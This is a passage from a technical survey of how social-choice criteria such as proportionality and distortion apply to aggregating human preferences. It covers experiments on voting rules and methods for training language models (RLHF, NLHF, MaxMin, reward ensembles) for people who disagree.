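Baharav and colleagues tested five rules on preference data from earlier studies. The voters were 137 countries from the Moral Machine survey, 404 people who judged which patients should receive a kidney, and 19 people who judged which organisations should receive donations from the charity 412 Food Rescue. The researchers fitted a scoring vector to each voter's pairwise choices and weighted all voters in a dataset equally. They then drew 2,000 random batches of ten items from a spherically symmetric distribution and measured how much each voter agreed with each rule.

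Three of the rules each use one fixed vector, which is the average, the angular mean, or the *geometric median* (the vector that minimises the sum of unsquared straight-line distances to the voters' vectors). The other two, Borda and Proportional Sequential Borda (PSB), rank each batch separately.

On the original data, the choice of rule made almost no difference. All five rules had long-run levels of 11 for food rescue, 111 for the Moral Machine, and 132 to 135 for kidneys. The per-batch levels were somewhat lower, at about 10, 98 and 112 respectively. Voters mostly had similar preferences, with average angles between them of 21° in the Moral Machine data and about 60° in the other two datasets. The Moral Machine angle may be low partly because each country's vector combines many people's answers. The average and the angular mean were never more than 1.2° apart.

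To create more disagreement, Baharav and colleagues kept only two features from each dataset, choosing the pair that made the angles between voters vary the most. In the kidney dataset, these were a patient's past alcoholism and criminal record. Each cell below lists the long-run level first and the per-batch level second.

| Rule | Food rescue, two features | Kidneys, two features | Moral Machine, two features |
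|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.9, 1.9 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.2 |
| Angular mean | 2.8, 2.6 | 3.3, 2.1 | 1.9, 1.0 |
| Geometric median | 0.7, 0.7 | 4.5, 2.6 | 0.9, 0.5 |
| Borda | 1.7, 1.7 | 11, 6.6 | 4.5, 2.6 |
| PSB | 5.7, 5.4 | 76, 66 | 30, 26 |

The average is well below 1 on two of the three datasets, while the angular mean is at least 1 on all three, as the theory predicts for the long-run level. The angular mean is not always the best fixed rule, since the geometric median does better on the kidney data. Borda also does better than the angular mean on two datasets, although it has no proportionality guarantee.

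PSB also performs far better than its guarantee. It guarantees nothing to the 404 people in the kidney data, because their entitlements round down to zero, but it has by far the highest score.

How the rules rank also depends on the voters' weights. When Baharav and colleagues drew random weights once for each dataset, the average had a long-run level of 2.4 on the two-feature Moral Machine data, ahead of the angular mean's 1.5. On the kidney data, the angular mean's per-batch level fell to 0.8. The angular mean held up better when they made some directions much more common than others among the items.

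### From levels to actual agreement

A level of 3.3 sounds generous, but it is a multiple of a very small entitlement. With equal weights, dividing a level by the number of voters gives the share of pairs on which the worst-off voter agrees with the rule:

| Rule | Food rescue, two features | Kidneys, two features | Moral Machine, two features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entitlement | 5.3% | 0.25% | 0.7% |
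| Average | 10% | 0.07% | 0.3% |
| Angular mean | 15% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Geometric median | 4% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Borda | 9% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| PSB | 30% | 19% | 22% |

Under the angular mean, the worst-off person in the kidney data disagrees with the collective ranking on more than 99% of pairs. That person's vector is about 1.5° from the exact opposite of the collective vector. Even so, they get more than three times what they are due under the criterion.

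On the original data, the worst-off voter agrees on about 58% of pairs for food rescue, 33% for kidneys and 81% for the Moral Machine. The kidney dataset has the highest level of the three but the lowest agreement because it has the most voters, so levels from datasets of different sizes are not comparable.

Baharav and colleagues also drew random subsets of voters from the two-feature data and kept only the subsets in which voters differed very widely. As the subsets grew, the levels of the angular mean and PSB rose roughly in proportion to the number of voters, while those of the other three rules stayed near or below 1. By the same conversion, the worst-off voter's actual agreement stayed roughly constant under the angular mean and PSB but shrank towards zero under the other three. This result is stronger evidence for the angular mean than its scores on the full two-feature datasets.

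### Tossing a coin

When voters have equal weight, the long-run level of a random order is half the number of voters, which is 9.5 for food rescue, 202 for kidneys and 68.5 for the Moral Machine. This is higher than the level of any of the five rules on every two-feature dataset and on the original kidney data, where the highest level among the rules is 135.

A hospital should not rank patients at random just because doing so improves the worst case. A random order raises the worst-off person's agreement from 33% to 50%, but it lowers most other people's. The angles between the 404 people imply that the average person agrees with the angular mean on at least 66% of pairs. A random order would also get a pair wrong half the time even if all 404 people agreed about it.

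A level of 1 is therefore better treated as a minimum standard than as a score to maximise. To choose among rules that meet it, designers need another measure, such as average agreement or a requirement to respect unanimous preferences. A random order does somewhat worse on per-batch levels, because in any one batch it will suit some people much better than others.

### Splitting a bloc

Small differences of opinion can also change a rule's score greatly. Suppose 600 of a food charity's 1,000 volunteers share one vector, and the other 400 share a vector 179.5° away. The average is 1° from the majority's vector, so the 400 agree with its rankings on 0.8% of pairs. They are due agreement on 40% of pairs, so the average has a level of 0.02.

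Suppose instead that the 400 vectors are spread evenly between 179° and 180° from the majority's, in the same direction around a circle. Nobody's vector has moved by more than half a degree, and the average is still 1° from the majority's. But the 400 volunteers are now separate types, each due only 0.1% of pairs. The worst-off of them agrees on about 0.6%, more than five times their due. The lowest level is now the majority's, at about 1.7, because it is due 60% and gets over 99%. The average now passes comfortably, where before it failed almost completely, even though 40% of the volunteers still lose almost every pair.

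The angular mean gives the 400 about 40% of pairs in both cases, since it depends on the vectors and hardly changes when they move slightly. This is better than the criterion requires, but the criterion does not capture this once the bloc has split. The experiments have the same problem, since every voter in them is a separate type.

Group guarantees that don't require identical preferences avoid the problem. Under PSB, Lederer's bound would still guarantee the 400 volunteers an average agreement of about a tenth of the pairs. Researchers could also cluster voters and compare each cluster's average agreement with its share of the population, though the results would depend on how similar voters must be to share a cluster.

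### How much should rare profiles count?

All five rules performed almost identically on the original data, which suggests that worst cases may not matter much in practice. In *Beyond the worst case*, Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023) similarly object that distortion may not explain why some rules work well in real elections, because it evaluates a rule on the profile where the rule does worst, however rare that profile is.

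Worst cases can make a good rule look worse than a poor one. Suppose half the voters rank four options a, b, c, d and the other half rank them d, b, c, a. Borda elects b, which is everyone's second choice. If each voter values only their favourite, b is worth nothing to anyone, so Borda's distortion is infinite. Plurality would elect a or d and do much better. But voters who see no difference between their last three options seem unlikely to all put b second.

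Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, assume instead that voters make random errors, and are more likely to misorder two options if they value them almost equally. Voters who see no difference between three options then rank them in random order, and the bad case disappears. Suppose a voter has a 99.3% chance of ranking an option worth 1 above an option worth 0, and a 62% chance of correctly ordering two options whose values differ by 0.1. In a large election, Borda's distortion is then at most about 5.1 for any number of options, while plurality's can be almost 49 with 100 options.

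The average's failure is less fragile. A 30% minority gets less than its due whenever its vector is more than about 146° from the majority's, so small errors in measuring people's preferences would not remove the problem.

Average-case results depend heavily on the assumed distribution of voters' values. Caragiannis and Fehrs draw each voter's value for each option independently from the same distribution, and find that every voting rule can still lose a factor that grows in proportion to the number of options. In their example, almost every value is 0, so voters order most options at random and the rankings contain almost no useful information. If the values are spread evenly between two limits, even choosing an option at random loses at most a factor of two. Independent draws also leave out the groups of like-minded people that proportionality is meant to protect.

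The best reply to the objection is that people contest fairness mainly when they disagree. Almost any sensible rule will satisfy a population with similar preferences, so data from that population cannot show which rule treats minorities well. The two-feature datasets do test this, but the researchers selected features to increase disagreement, so the datasets don't show how often such disagreement occurs. Even in the original kidney data, some people's vectors were 147° apart, and elections like those in Phillips County show that populations can divide into lasting blocs.

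Protecting against bad profiles also has little downside when voters agree, because the average and the angular mean then produce almost the same rankings. If voters disagree strongly, though, the angular mean may put weight on features that nobody cares about.

A designer who knows the profile can measure a rule's performance on it directly. *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, by Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026), gives a fast method for computing distortion on a known profile. They prove that there is always a worst case in which each voter values their top few options equally and the rest at zero, so a computer needs to check only how many options each voter values. For proportionality, the designer can rank sample batches and count agreements, as Baharav and colleagues did. A worst-case guarantee is most useful when the designer cannot measure performance directly, or when the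 population may change after the weights are fixed.

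## Training one language model for people who disagree

Developers of language models rarely know the preferences of each person they serve. They usually train one model for everyone on a large collection of people's choices between pairs of answers, often with no record of which choices came from the same person.

### Where RLHF aggregates preferences

The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which has four steps:

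1. The developer starts with a *reference model*, a language model that can already write fluent answers.
2. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and choose the one they prefer.
3. The developer fits a *reward model*, which gives every answer a single score. Under the usual *Bradley-Terry* assumption, the probability that a person picks one answer over another is σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between their scores.
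4. Further training makes the language model give high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the reference model.

Step 3 aggregates people's preferences by summarising their conflicting choices in one score. Step 4 then determines how strongly a higher score influences the language model. A popular shortcut, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), merges the two steps and adjusts the model directly.

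Suppose users ask for feedback on a short story, and the model can give a blunt, balanced or gentle answer. Most people (70%) rank the answers in that order, and the other 30% rank them in reverse. Halpern and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, the reward model ranks answers by Borda score, which here is the probability that a random annotator prefers an answer to a randomly chosen alternative. The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted win rate equal to its actual win rate, which is its Borda score. A higher reward score means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

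The blunt answer wins 70% of its comparisons, the balanced answer 50% and the gentle answer 30%. The gentle answer therefore comes last, although 30% of people like it best and nobody likes the balanced answer best.

The fitted scores are about 0.58 for the blunt answer, 0 for the balanced one and −0.58 for the gentle one. After step 4, an answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by e^(score/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty. If the reference model gives all three answers equally often, then with a λ of 1, 53% of answers are blunt, 30% balanced and 17% gentle. With a λ of 0.1, 99.7% are blunt and about one in 100,000 is gentle.

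If only the blunt and gentle answers were available, a model trained with a λ of 1 would give them exactly 70% and 30% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove more generally that when a model chooses between two answers with the fitted probabilities, and users' prompts resemble the training prompts, pooled RLHF has the same expected effect on each person as following a randomly drawn annotator on every prompt. With two answers, then, the minority loses its share in step 4, when training pushes the model towards the higher score. Many developers also replace conflicting labels with the majority's choice before step 3, which removes the 30% from the data.

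The Borda ranking depends on the mix of answers the developer compares. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally large groups of people who prefer different answers. When a third answer's share of the comparison data rises from 2% to 4%, the other two swap places in the ranking, even with unlimited data. Among 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys, changing the mix of options could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136.

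Real reward models also use the same parameters to score many answers, so they may not reproduce the Borda ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model with limited features can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second.

### How much welfare the comparisons can lose

*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) compares answers directly instead of scoring them. It looks for a *policy*, meaning a probability for each answer, whose answers win at least half of all comparisons against those of any other policy. If one answer beats every other by a majority, NLHF gives that answer every time. If the majorities instead form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, it mixes answers.

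Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average welfare each method can lose. They assume that each person gives every answer a value between 0 and 1, and chooses an answer worth u over one worth v with probability σ(β(u − v)). β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. When β is 5, as in the earlier example of random voting errors, people choose that answer 62% of the time if the values differ by 0.1 and almost always if they differ by 1.

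Suppose 81% of people value answer a at 0.1 and answer b at 0, while the other 19% value a at 0 and b at 1. Answer a wins 50.5% of comparisons, so without a penalty both RLHF and NLHF give it every time. Its average value is 0.081, compared with 0.19 for b, so the distortion is about 2.3.

Gölz and colleagues prove that no method with one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion much below β/2 when β is large. NLHF achieves this bound. RLHF's worst case is at least about β and at most of the order of β². When training limits how far the model can move from the reference model, distortion is measured against the best policy within the same limit. NLHF keeps its guarantee, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, and it has no upper bound if the two answers in a pair are not chosen independently.

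The proof for NLHF has three steps:

1. Against the answer with the highest average value, NLHF's answers win at least as often as they lose.
2. If an NLHF answer is worth u to someone and the best answer is worth v, the probability of a win minus that of a loss is at most 2β(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. This is because σ is steepest at zero and flattens out as the difference grows.
3. Averaging over people shows that NLHF's average welfare is at least 4ℓ times the best possible. When β is 5, that is 39%, which corresponds to a distortion of about 2.5.

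This guarantee concerns the average, so it does not protect minorities. In an example from *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, people split almost evenly between two answers, and both methods always give the one with slightly more support.

### Giving each favourite its share

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* presents a method called *population-proportional alignment*, which uses only the percentages from pairwise comparisons. It has two steps:

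1. For each answer, find its worst result against any alternative. The percentage who chose the answer in that comparison is an upper limit, u, on the share of people whose favourite it is, because all of them would have chosen it.
2. Give each answer a probability equal to its u divided by the sum of all the u's.

In the feedback example, the limits are 70% for the blunt answer and 30% for each of the others. They add up to 130%, so dividing each by 1.3 gives probabilities of 54%, 23% and 23%. Each type's favourite therefore gets 77% of its proportional share.

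Nobody ranks the balanced answer first, but it gets 23% because different populations can produce the same pairwise percentages, as the discussion of random dictatorship showed. In another population with these percentages, the balanced answer is the favourite of 30% of people and the gentle answer is nobody's favourite. With M possible answers, no method that uses only pairwise percentages can guarantee every favourite more than 2/M of its proportional share.

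The method satisfies four axioms:

- *Monotonicity*: moving an answer up in someone's ranking never lowers its probability.
- *Pareto efficiency*: if everyone prefers one answer to another, the policy favours it.
- *Population-proportional alignment*: every favourite gets at least some positive fraction of its share, and the data show how large that fraction is.
- *Population-bounded manipulability*: by misreporting, a group with share w can raise its favourite's probability to at most (1 + w)/2.

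RLHF and NLHF violate even the weakest forms of the last two. For a 30% minority, the limit on manipulation is 65%, but it is often tighter. In the feedback example, the minority can gain by pretending to like the balanced answer least, which lowers that answer's u to zero and raises the gentle answer's probability from 23% to 30%. The minority cannot raise it further, so here lying gives it only its proportional share.

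Some developers may want to favour a *Condorcet winner*, an answer that beats every other by a majority. No rule can always choose a Condorcet winner and also give every favourite a positive share. A soft-max version of the method compromises by multiplying each u by e^(su) before dividing by the sum. When s is 0, this is the original method, and as s grows, the probability of the answer with the highest u approaches 100%. In the feedback example, the blunt answer's probability is 64% when s is 1 and 98.5% when s is 10.

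The researchers tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF's choice beat a random film in 78% of comparisons and NLHF's in 77%, but both gave some people's favourite no chance. The original method won only 60% of comparisons, but every favourite got at least 49% of its share. As s increased, the results moved towards RLHF's.

The method had less success with a language model. When the researchers trained a small model on synthetic preferences among ten colours, the favourite colour that fell furthest short of its share got 9% of that share, compared with zero under DPO. On more realistic prompts, where groups preferred different styles of answer, the corresponding figures were 50% for the method and 38% for DPO. The results on these prompts are less precise because another language model provided the comparisons and judged which group each answer suited.

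### Training for the worst-off type

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single reward model with several, one for each type of person. It estimates these by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing which type made each choice and refitting each type's rewards. It then trains the language model to maximise the lowest expected reward among the types.

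Suppose both types in the feedback example value their favourite answer at 1, the balanced answer at 0.6 and their least favourite at 0. Max-min training produces a model that always gives the balanced answer, so each type gets 0.6. Always giving the blunt answer would raise the average to 0.7 but give the minority 0.

Max-min training also has practical problems. *MPO* (2025) points to unstable training and the computation needed to fit several reward models. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, argue that basing each update on only the worst-off group wastes information in the other groups' rewards. Their method keeps a running average of each group's reward and gives groups with lower averages more weight. For two groups with averages of 0.8 and 0.7, the weights are 27% and 73%. When the groups' rewards are almost equal, the method switches to a plain average.

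Srewa and colleagues tested APPA on opinion surveys, where models had to predict how each country or US demographic group would answer. When Llama-3.2-3B ranked the possible answers to US questions, APPA had an average score of 0.499 and a worst-group score of 0.285. Training on the minimum instead raised the worst-group score by 0.009, to 0.294, but lowered the average by 0.065, to 0.434.

In most of the other tests, APPA did better on both measures. On the international survey, for example, Gemma-2-2B trained with APPA reached an average of 0.861 and a worst-group score of 0.843 when it predicted how answers were distributed. APPA could beat max-min training even on the worst-group score, which max-min training aims to maximize, and this suggests that the problem lay in the training process. But when the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, did the same task for US groups, max-min training had the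 higher average, 0.823 against 0.780. Srewa and colleagues also used another model to estimate the groups' opinions, so the scores measure agreement with that model's predictions.

### Averaging rewards and limiting harm

Shirali and colleagues object to max-min because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. If we add 10 to each of the minority's values in the feedback example, nobody's choices change. But the majority is now worst off under every policy, so max-min training switches from the balanced answer to the blunt one. The change raises every answer's average by 3 points, so the answer with the highest average stays the same. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards can score each answer without this ambiguity. They recommend the plain average over people.

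The theorem covers only rules that score an answer from the types' rewards for that answer alone. A designer can avoid it by measuring how much better or worse each type does than with a random answer, because adding a constant to a type's rewards leaves that difference unchanged. Averaging rewards also depends on the debatable assumption that differences in reward measure strength of preference. In the Bradley-Terry model, people who choose more consistently have larger differences in reward, so they have more influence on the average, even if they are only more careful.

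Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise average welfare but set a floor for every person or group. They measure welfare relative to a random choice, so a floor of zero means nobody does worse than with a model that answers at random. This is equivalent to maximising a weighted average in which people who would otherwise fall below their floor get extra weight. Setting everyone's floor at the highest level that everyone can reach at once gives the max-min solution.

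In a test on the preferences of 2,387 annotators over language model answers, some annotators did worse than with random answers under each of three methods: pooled RLHF, random dictatorship and maximising average welfare. Setting a floor on each annotator's welfare prevented this but lowered the average. Most of that reduction came from a small number of annotators whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

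### One prompt under each method

The table shows the results of applying the methods to the feedback prompt, with the values 1, 0.6 and 0. The results assume that people always choose the answer they value more and that training doesn't penalize diverging from the reference model.

| Method | Blunt | Balanced | Gentle | Value to the 70% | Value to the 30% | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
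| RLHF, NLHF or average reward | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Average reward with a floor | 11% | 89% | 0% | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Max-min | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Population-proportional | 54% | 23% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Random dictatorship | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

The floor is 0.53, which is what each type would get from a random answer. If both types valued the balanced answer at 0.8 instead of 0.6, maximising the average reward would mean always giving that answer. RLHF, NLHF and the population-proportional method would give the same results as before, because neither type's ranking would change.

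### Does a random mix of answers serve anyone?

A prompt is the closest counterpart to a batch. But a user normally sees only one answer to a prompt, so a minority can get its share only over many prompts. A random mix gives the minority its share if the same disagreement comes up repeatedly. Maximising the average reward can also do this if the minority cares more about some prompts than others. A 30% minority then gets the answer it prefers whenever it has more than 7/3 times as much at stake per person as the majority.

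Randomising has a serious drawback when answers are private. Under the population-proportional method, users get gentle feedback 23% of the time whether they want gentle or blunt feedback, so many of the answers meant for the minority go to users who want blunt ones. If both types ask equally often, only about 45% of users get their favourite answer, compared with 70% if the model is always blunt.

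The case for a mix is stronger when the same people are affected by all of the model's decisions, such as when it repeatedly selects projects for a town. Even then, as with the ten decisions, a good enough compromise is better for everyone. If the balanced answer has a value of 0.8 to each type, it is better than the 70/30 mix for both.

If the model knows who is asking, it can often avoid the conflict. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider two equally large types of user, each valuing only its own favourite. Any fixed mix of the two favourites has an average value of 1/2, but giving each type its favourite raises this to 1. Their method learns one policy that depends on users' group memberships, and it gives every listed group the distortion guarantee that NLHF gives the whole population, even when the groups overlap.

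They tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, grouped by characteristics such as age, gender and coffee expertise. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. Choosing a coffee at random scored 1.12, so most of the improvement over NLHF didn't require learning anything about the groups. In a second test, a language model provided the ratings, and the options included some factually wrong answers. Random choice did much worse in this test, scoring 1.74, while the method scored 1.07.

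Like proportional shares, personalisation is less suitable for questions of fact or for answers that could harm other people.

### When nobody has recorded the types

Most alternatives to RLHF require information about which annotators belong to the same group. Without it, even the average reward can't be determined. In the earlier example with answers a and b, 81% of people slightly preferred a, 19% strongly preferred b, and a won 50.5% of comparisons. Answer a would also win 50.5% of comparisons if everyone valued it very slightly more than b. The average reward is higher for b in the first population and for a in the second, but the anonymous comparisons look the same in both.

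Recording which choices came from the same person helps a great deal. If each person judged the pair twice, 31% of the first population would choose a both times, compared with 26% of the second. Shirali and colleagues use paired choices to estimate how much people disagree and correct DPO for it. In a simulation, the correction moved the model towards the answers with the highest average reward. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the whole distribution of types, under some conditions on how preferences vary.

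Shirali and colleagues also consider data in which every type judges every pair. The odds that all types choose a rather than all choosing b equal e raised to the sum of their reward differences, so a developer can learn the average reward from the unanimous cases alone. In a test with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length conversations, this raised the trained model's agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the method discards every case in which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no method that trains the language model directly in this way can use those cases and still guarantee finding the right policy. Fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging them does use those cases, but it takes more computation.

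The population-proportional method needs no labels, which is its main advantage. However, it estimates shares among annotators, not users. If 30% of users but only 10% of annotators want gentle feedback, the method will aim for about 10%. Developers can correct this only if they know something about both populations.

### Priorities that comparisons cannot express

Better records would not reveal everything that people want from a model. An annotator may think the model should give gentle feedback to about a third of users. Because this is what Flanigan and Si call an inseparable concern, a single choice between a blunt and a gentle answer cannot express it. If the annotator chooses the blunt answer two times out of three, a reward model will treat the variation as noise around a mild preference for bluntness. Single choices cannot express concerns about egalitarianism or equal treatment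 either.

A designer can still impose proportionality despite this objection. In the feedback example, the designer needed only people's preferences among answers and supplied the rule for combining them. But the designer cannot learn from the same comparisons whether people would endorse that rule. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people about such priorities directly, in their own words or through structured questions, and using what they say to interpret their comparisons. People will probably disagree about the priorities too, so the designer will still need a rule for combining their views.

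## Representing a population by a small set of viewpoints

A model that gives everyone the same answer to a contested question has to favour some views over others. A developer can avoid part of this problem by having the model present several answers, or by training several models. The resulting set resembles a committee whose members are viewpoints, so the criteria for committees and rankings also apply. The best criterion depends on what the set is for.

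### Three forms of pluralism

In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways a model can respond to disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their example, 50% of people want broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions and 20% want no change.

*Overton pluralism* means presenting the range of reasonable answers, which here is all three positions. Researchers measure *coverage*, the fraction of human-supported views that the model presents, and *validity*, the fraction of the presented views that people actually support. If a model lists four positions and only two match any of the residents' three, its coverage is 2/3 and its validity is 1/2. The closest proportionality criterion is justified representation, which gives one place to any large enough group that agrees on a candidate. But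 if there is room for only two positions, a group must include at least half the population to be guaranteed a place, so the criterion may allow a model to omit a view that Overton pluralism would include.

Under *steerable pluralism*, the model follows a perspective that the user specifies, such as giving priority to people with limited mobility. The model's answers can change a lot without representing that perspective faithfully. Suppose 60% of a group support a policy, and the model estimates 40% by default and 90% when told to answer as that group. The instruction moves the estimate in the right direction but increases its error from 20 to 30 percentage points. A group's share of the population doesn't matter once the user has chosen a perspective, but it does matter if the developer can offer only k perspectives to n people. A natural criterion is then the core, which requires that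 no group of n/k people all prefer the same omitted perspective to every perspective offered.

*Distributional pluralism* means matching the frequency of each view, so the model gives the three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. This is the simplest form of proportionality. A common measure is the total variation distance, the amount of probability that would have to move to make two distributions equal. Wu and Bodhwani show that this distance can be small even when a model leaves out a minority view. For example, if a group's answers split 70/20/10 and a model predicts 70/30/0, the distance is only 0.1, although the model omits the answer given by one person in ten.

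Wu and Bodhwani surveyed 70 works up to October 2026 and found 29 that specified both a form of pluralism and the people whose judgments defined success. When each combination of form and population is counted separately, 18 concerned distributional pluralism, 16 steerable pluralism and four Overton pluralism. None of the four Overton cases checked coverage for separate countries or social groups.

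### Ensembles of reward functions

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward functions instead of one. Each function in this *ensemble* has a weight, and the developer can train a separate language model on each. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the functions that prefer one answer have a total weight equal to the share of annotators who prefer it. If p* is the annotators' share and p̂ is the functions' weight, the ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated when

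E[(p̂ − p*)²] ≤ ε,

where the average is over random prompts and pairs of answers. An ε of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of ten percentage points.

In the story-feedback example, 70% of people rank the answers blunt, balanced, gentle, and 30% rank them in reverse. A single function that uses the majority's ranking has an error of 0.3² = 0.09 on every pair. Two functions, one for each ranking, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, have no error.

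The number of functions needed depends on the desired accuracy, not on the size of the population. Suppose we draw k annotators at random and give their reward functions equal weight. If a share p of the population prefers one answer of a pair, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one draw has an error no larger than the average, so some ensemble of 25 functions has a squared error ε of at most 0.01. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needs to grow only in proportion to 1/ε.

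Finding a good ensemble is harder because developers never see anyone's full reward function. Even with a single prompt and exact percentages for every pair of answers, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble unless P = NP. Halpern and colleagues therefore use a heuristic. They fit one reward model to the annotators' percentages, fit the next to the remaining errors, readjust all the weights, and repeat.

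The experiments used four datasets with several judgments per pair of answers, and up to eight reward models built on Llama-3-8B. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four models had a lower error than any single function that picks one answer from each pair can achieve. The gains tapered off at around six models. The models also ranked the same answers differently from one another.

This is a lenient comparison, because a standard reward model also predicts a percentage for each pair. In the feedback example, it predicts splits of about 64%, 64% and 76% where the true figure is 70%, a mean squared error of only about 0.004. The ensemble's main advantage comes in further training, which pushes a single language model towards the highest-scoring answer, whereas an ensemble produces several models that can give different answers.

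However, those favourites may not be the population's, since pairwise percentages do not determine first choices. These three functions also split every pair 70 to 30:

| Weight | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | blunt, balanced, gentle |
| 30% | blunt, gentle, balanced |
| 30% | balanced, gentle, blunt |

This ensemble is perfectly calibrated, but none of its functions ranks the gentle answer first. Halpern and colleagues note that to prevent this, developers would have to ask people to rank several answers or pick the best of them.

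An ensemble can serve all three forms of pluralism. The system can show an answer from every model, let the user choose a model, or pick a model at random for each request, with probabilities set by the models' weights.

### Compressing many rankings into a few

Pairwise calibration averages over pairs, so an ensemble can satisfy it despite large errors on a few of them. In *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, Halpern and colleagues set requirements that leave no exceptions. They replace n people's rankings with k output rankings, so every n/k people are worth one output. They define three criteria:

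- *Positional proportionality*: if at least t × n/k people put an item in their first ℓ places, at least t outputs must do so.
- *Pairwise proportionality*: if at least t × n/k people rank x above y, at least t outputs must do so.
- *Proportionality for solid coalitions*: if at least t × n/k people put the same set of items above all others, at least t outputs must do so.

In a small example from the paper, four people rank three items and there are two outputs, so any two people who agree on something can claim one output. Two people rank the items a, b, c, one ranks them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, a, b.

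| Outputs | Positional | Pairwise | Solid coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, c, b and c, b, a | yes | no | no |
| b, a, c and c, a, b | no | yes | no |
| a, b, c and b, a, c | no | no | yes |
| a, b, c and c, a, b | yes | yes | yes |

Neither output in the first pair ranks *b* above *c*, although three of the four people do. Neither output in the second pair ranks *a* first, although two people do. Both outputs in the third pair rank *c* last, although two people rank it first or second.

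#### Why positional proportionality is always possible

Some set of outputs always satisfies positional proportionality, and a simple procedure finds it:

1. For each item and each ℓ, calculate how many outputs must have the item in their first ℓ places.
2. Draw a grid with one column per output and one row per place. Fill it from the top, entering each item as many times as it is due by each row.
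3. Rearrange the items within each row until every column contains each item once.

Step 2 always has enough room because the n people's rankings have ℓn places in total in their top ℓ positions, so scaling down to k outputs requires at most ℓk cells in the first ℓ rows. Step 3 works because each item appears k times and each row has k cells, so any s items appear in at least s different rows. By Hall's marriage theorem, one can then pick a different item from each row to form the first column, and repeat this for the other columns. In the example, the rows are (a, b), (c, a) and (b, c), which give the outputs a, c, b and b, a, c.

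Halpern and colleagues use network flows to prove that proportionality for solid coalitions is always possible too.

#### Why pairwise proportionality can fail

Pairwise requirements can conflict because a ranking cannot contain a cycle. The counterexample for four people and two outputs has 24 items in four groups of six. In each group, six comparisons form a cycle. Everyone supports three of them, and only half the people support the other three. Both outputs must follow the unanimous comparisons, and each of the other comparisons must be followed by at least one output.

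If one output followed none of a group's half-supported comparisons, the other would have to follow all three and complete the cycle. So each output must follow at least one of these comparisons in every group. But further unanimous comparisons link the four groups in a ring, so any such output would contain a larger cycle.

Similar counterexamples exist whenever there are at least two outputs and at least two more people than outputs. They may be rare, since an exhaustive search for four people and two outputs found none with up to seven items. Doubling the support needed for each output would make the criterion achievable but nearly meaningless, because it could then be met by making half the outputs any ranking and the other half its reverse, whatever people wanted.

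Two kinds of preference structure rule out these conflicts. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the items lie on a line and each person has a favourite and likes other items less the further they are from it in either direction. Preferences about feedback that ranges from blunt to gentle might fit this pattern. An efficient algorithm can then meet all three criteria at once.

Preferences are *single-crossing* if people can stand in a line so that, for any two items, everyone who prefers one stands to one side of everyone who prefers the other. Choosing the rankings of evenly spaced people in this line then satisfies the pairwise and solid-coalition criteria. With 100 people and five outputs, one could choose the 20th, 40th, 60th, 80th and 100th rankings. If 60 people rank x above y, they stand at one end of the line and include three of the chosen five.

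### Electing statements that nobody has written

On Polis, an online platform that Taiwan has used for national policymaking, participants submit statements and vote on one another's. Choosing a few statements to represent the participants is a committee election, but the best statement of a group's view may be one that nobody submitted. In 2024, Sara Fish and colleagues proposed *generative social choice*, which treats every possible statement as a candidate.

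The method uses a language model for two tasks. A *generative query* asks for the statement that most people in a group would support, and a *discriminative query* asks how much a particular person would agree with a statement. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, added a limit on the total length. Suppose 50 people share 100 words, so each person is worth two words:

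1. Ask for statements of various lengths that as many people as possible would support at the highest level of agreement.
2. Add a statement if it has enough supporters to pay for its length. A 20-word statement needs ten.
3. Assign ten supporters to that statement and leave them out of later rounds.
4. When no statement qualifies, accept a lower level of agreement and continue.

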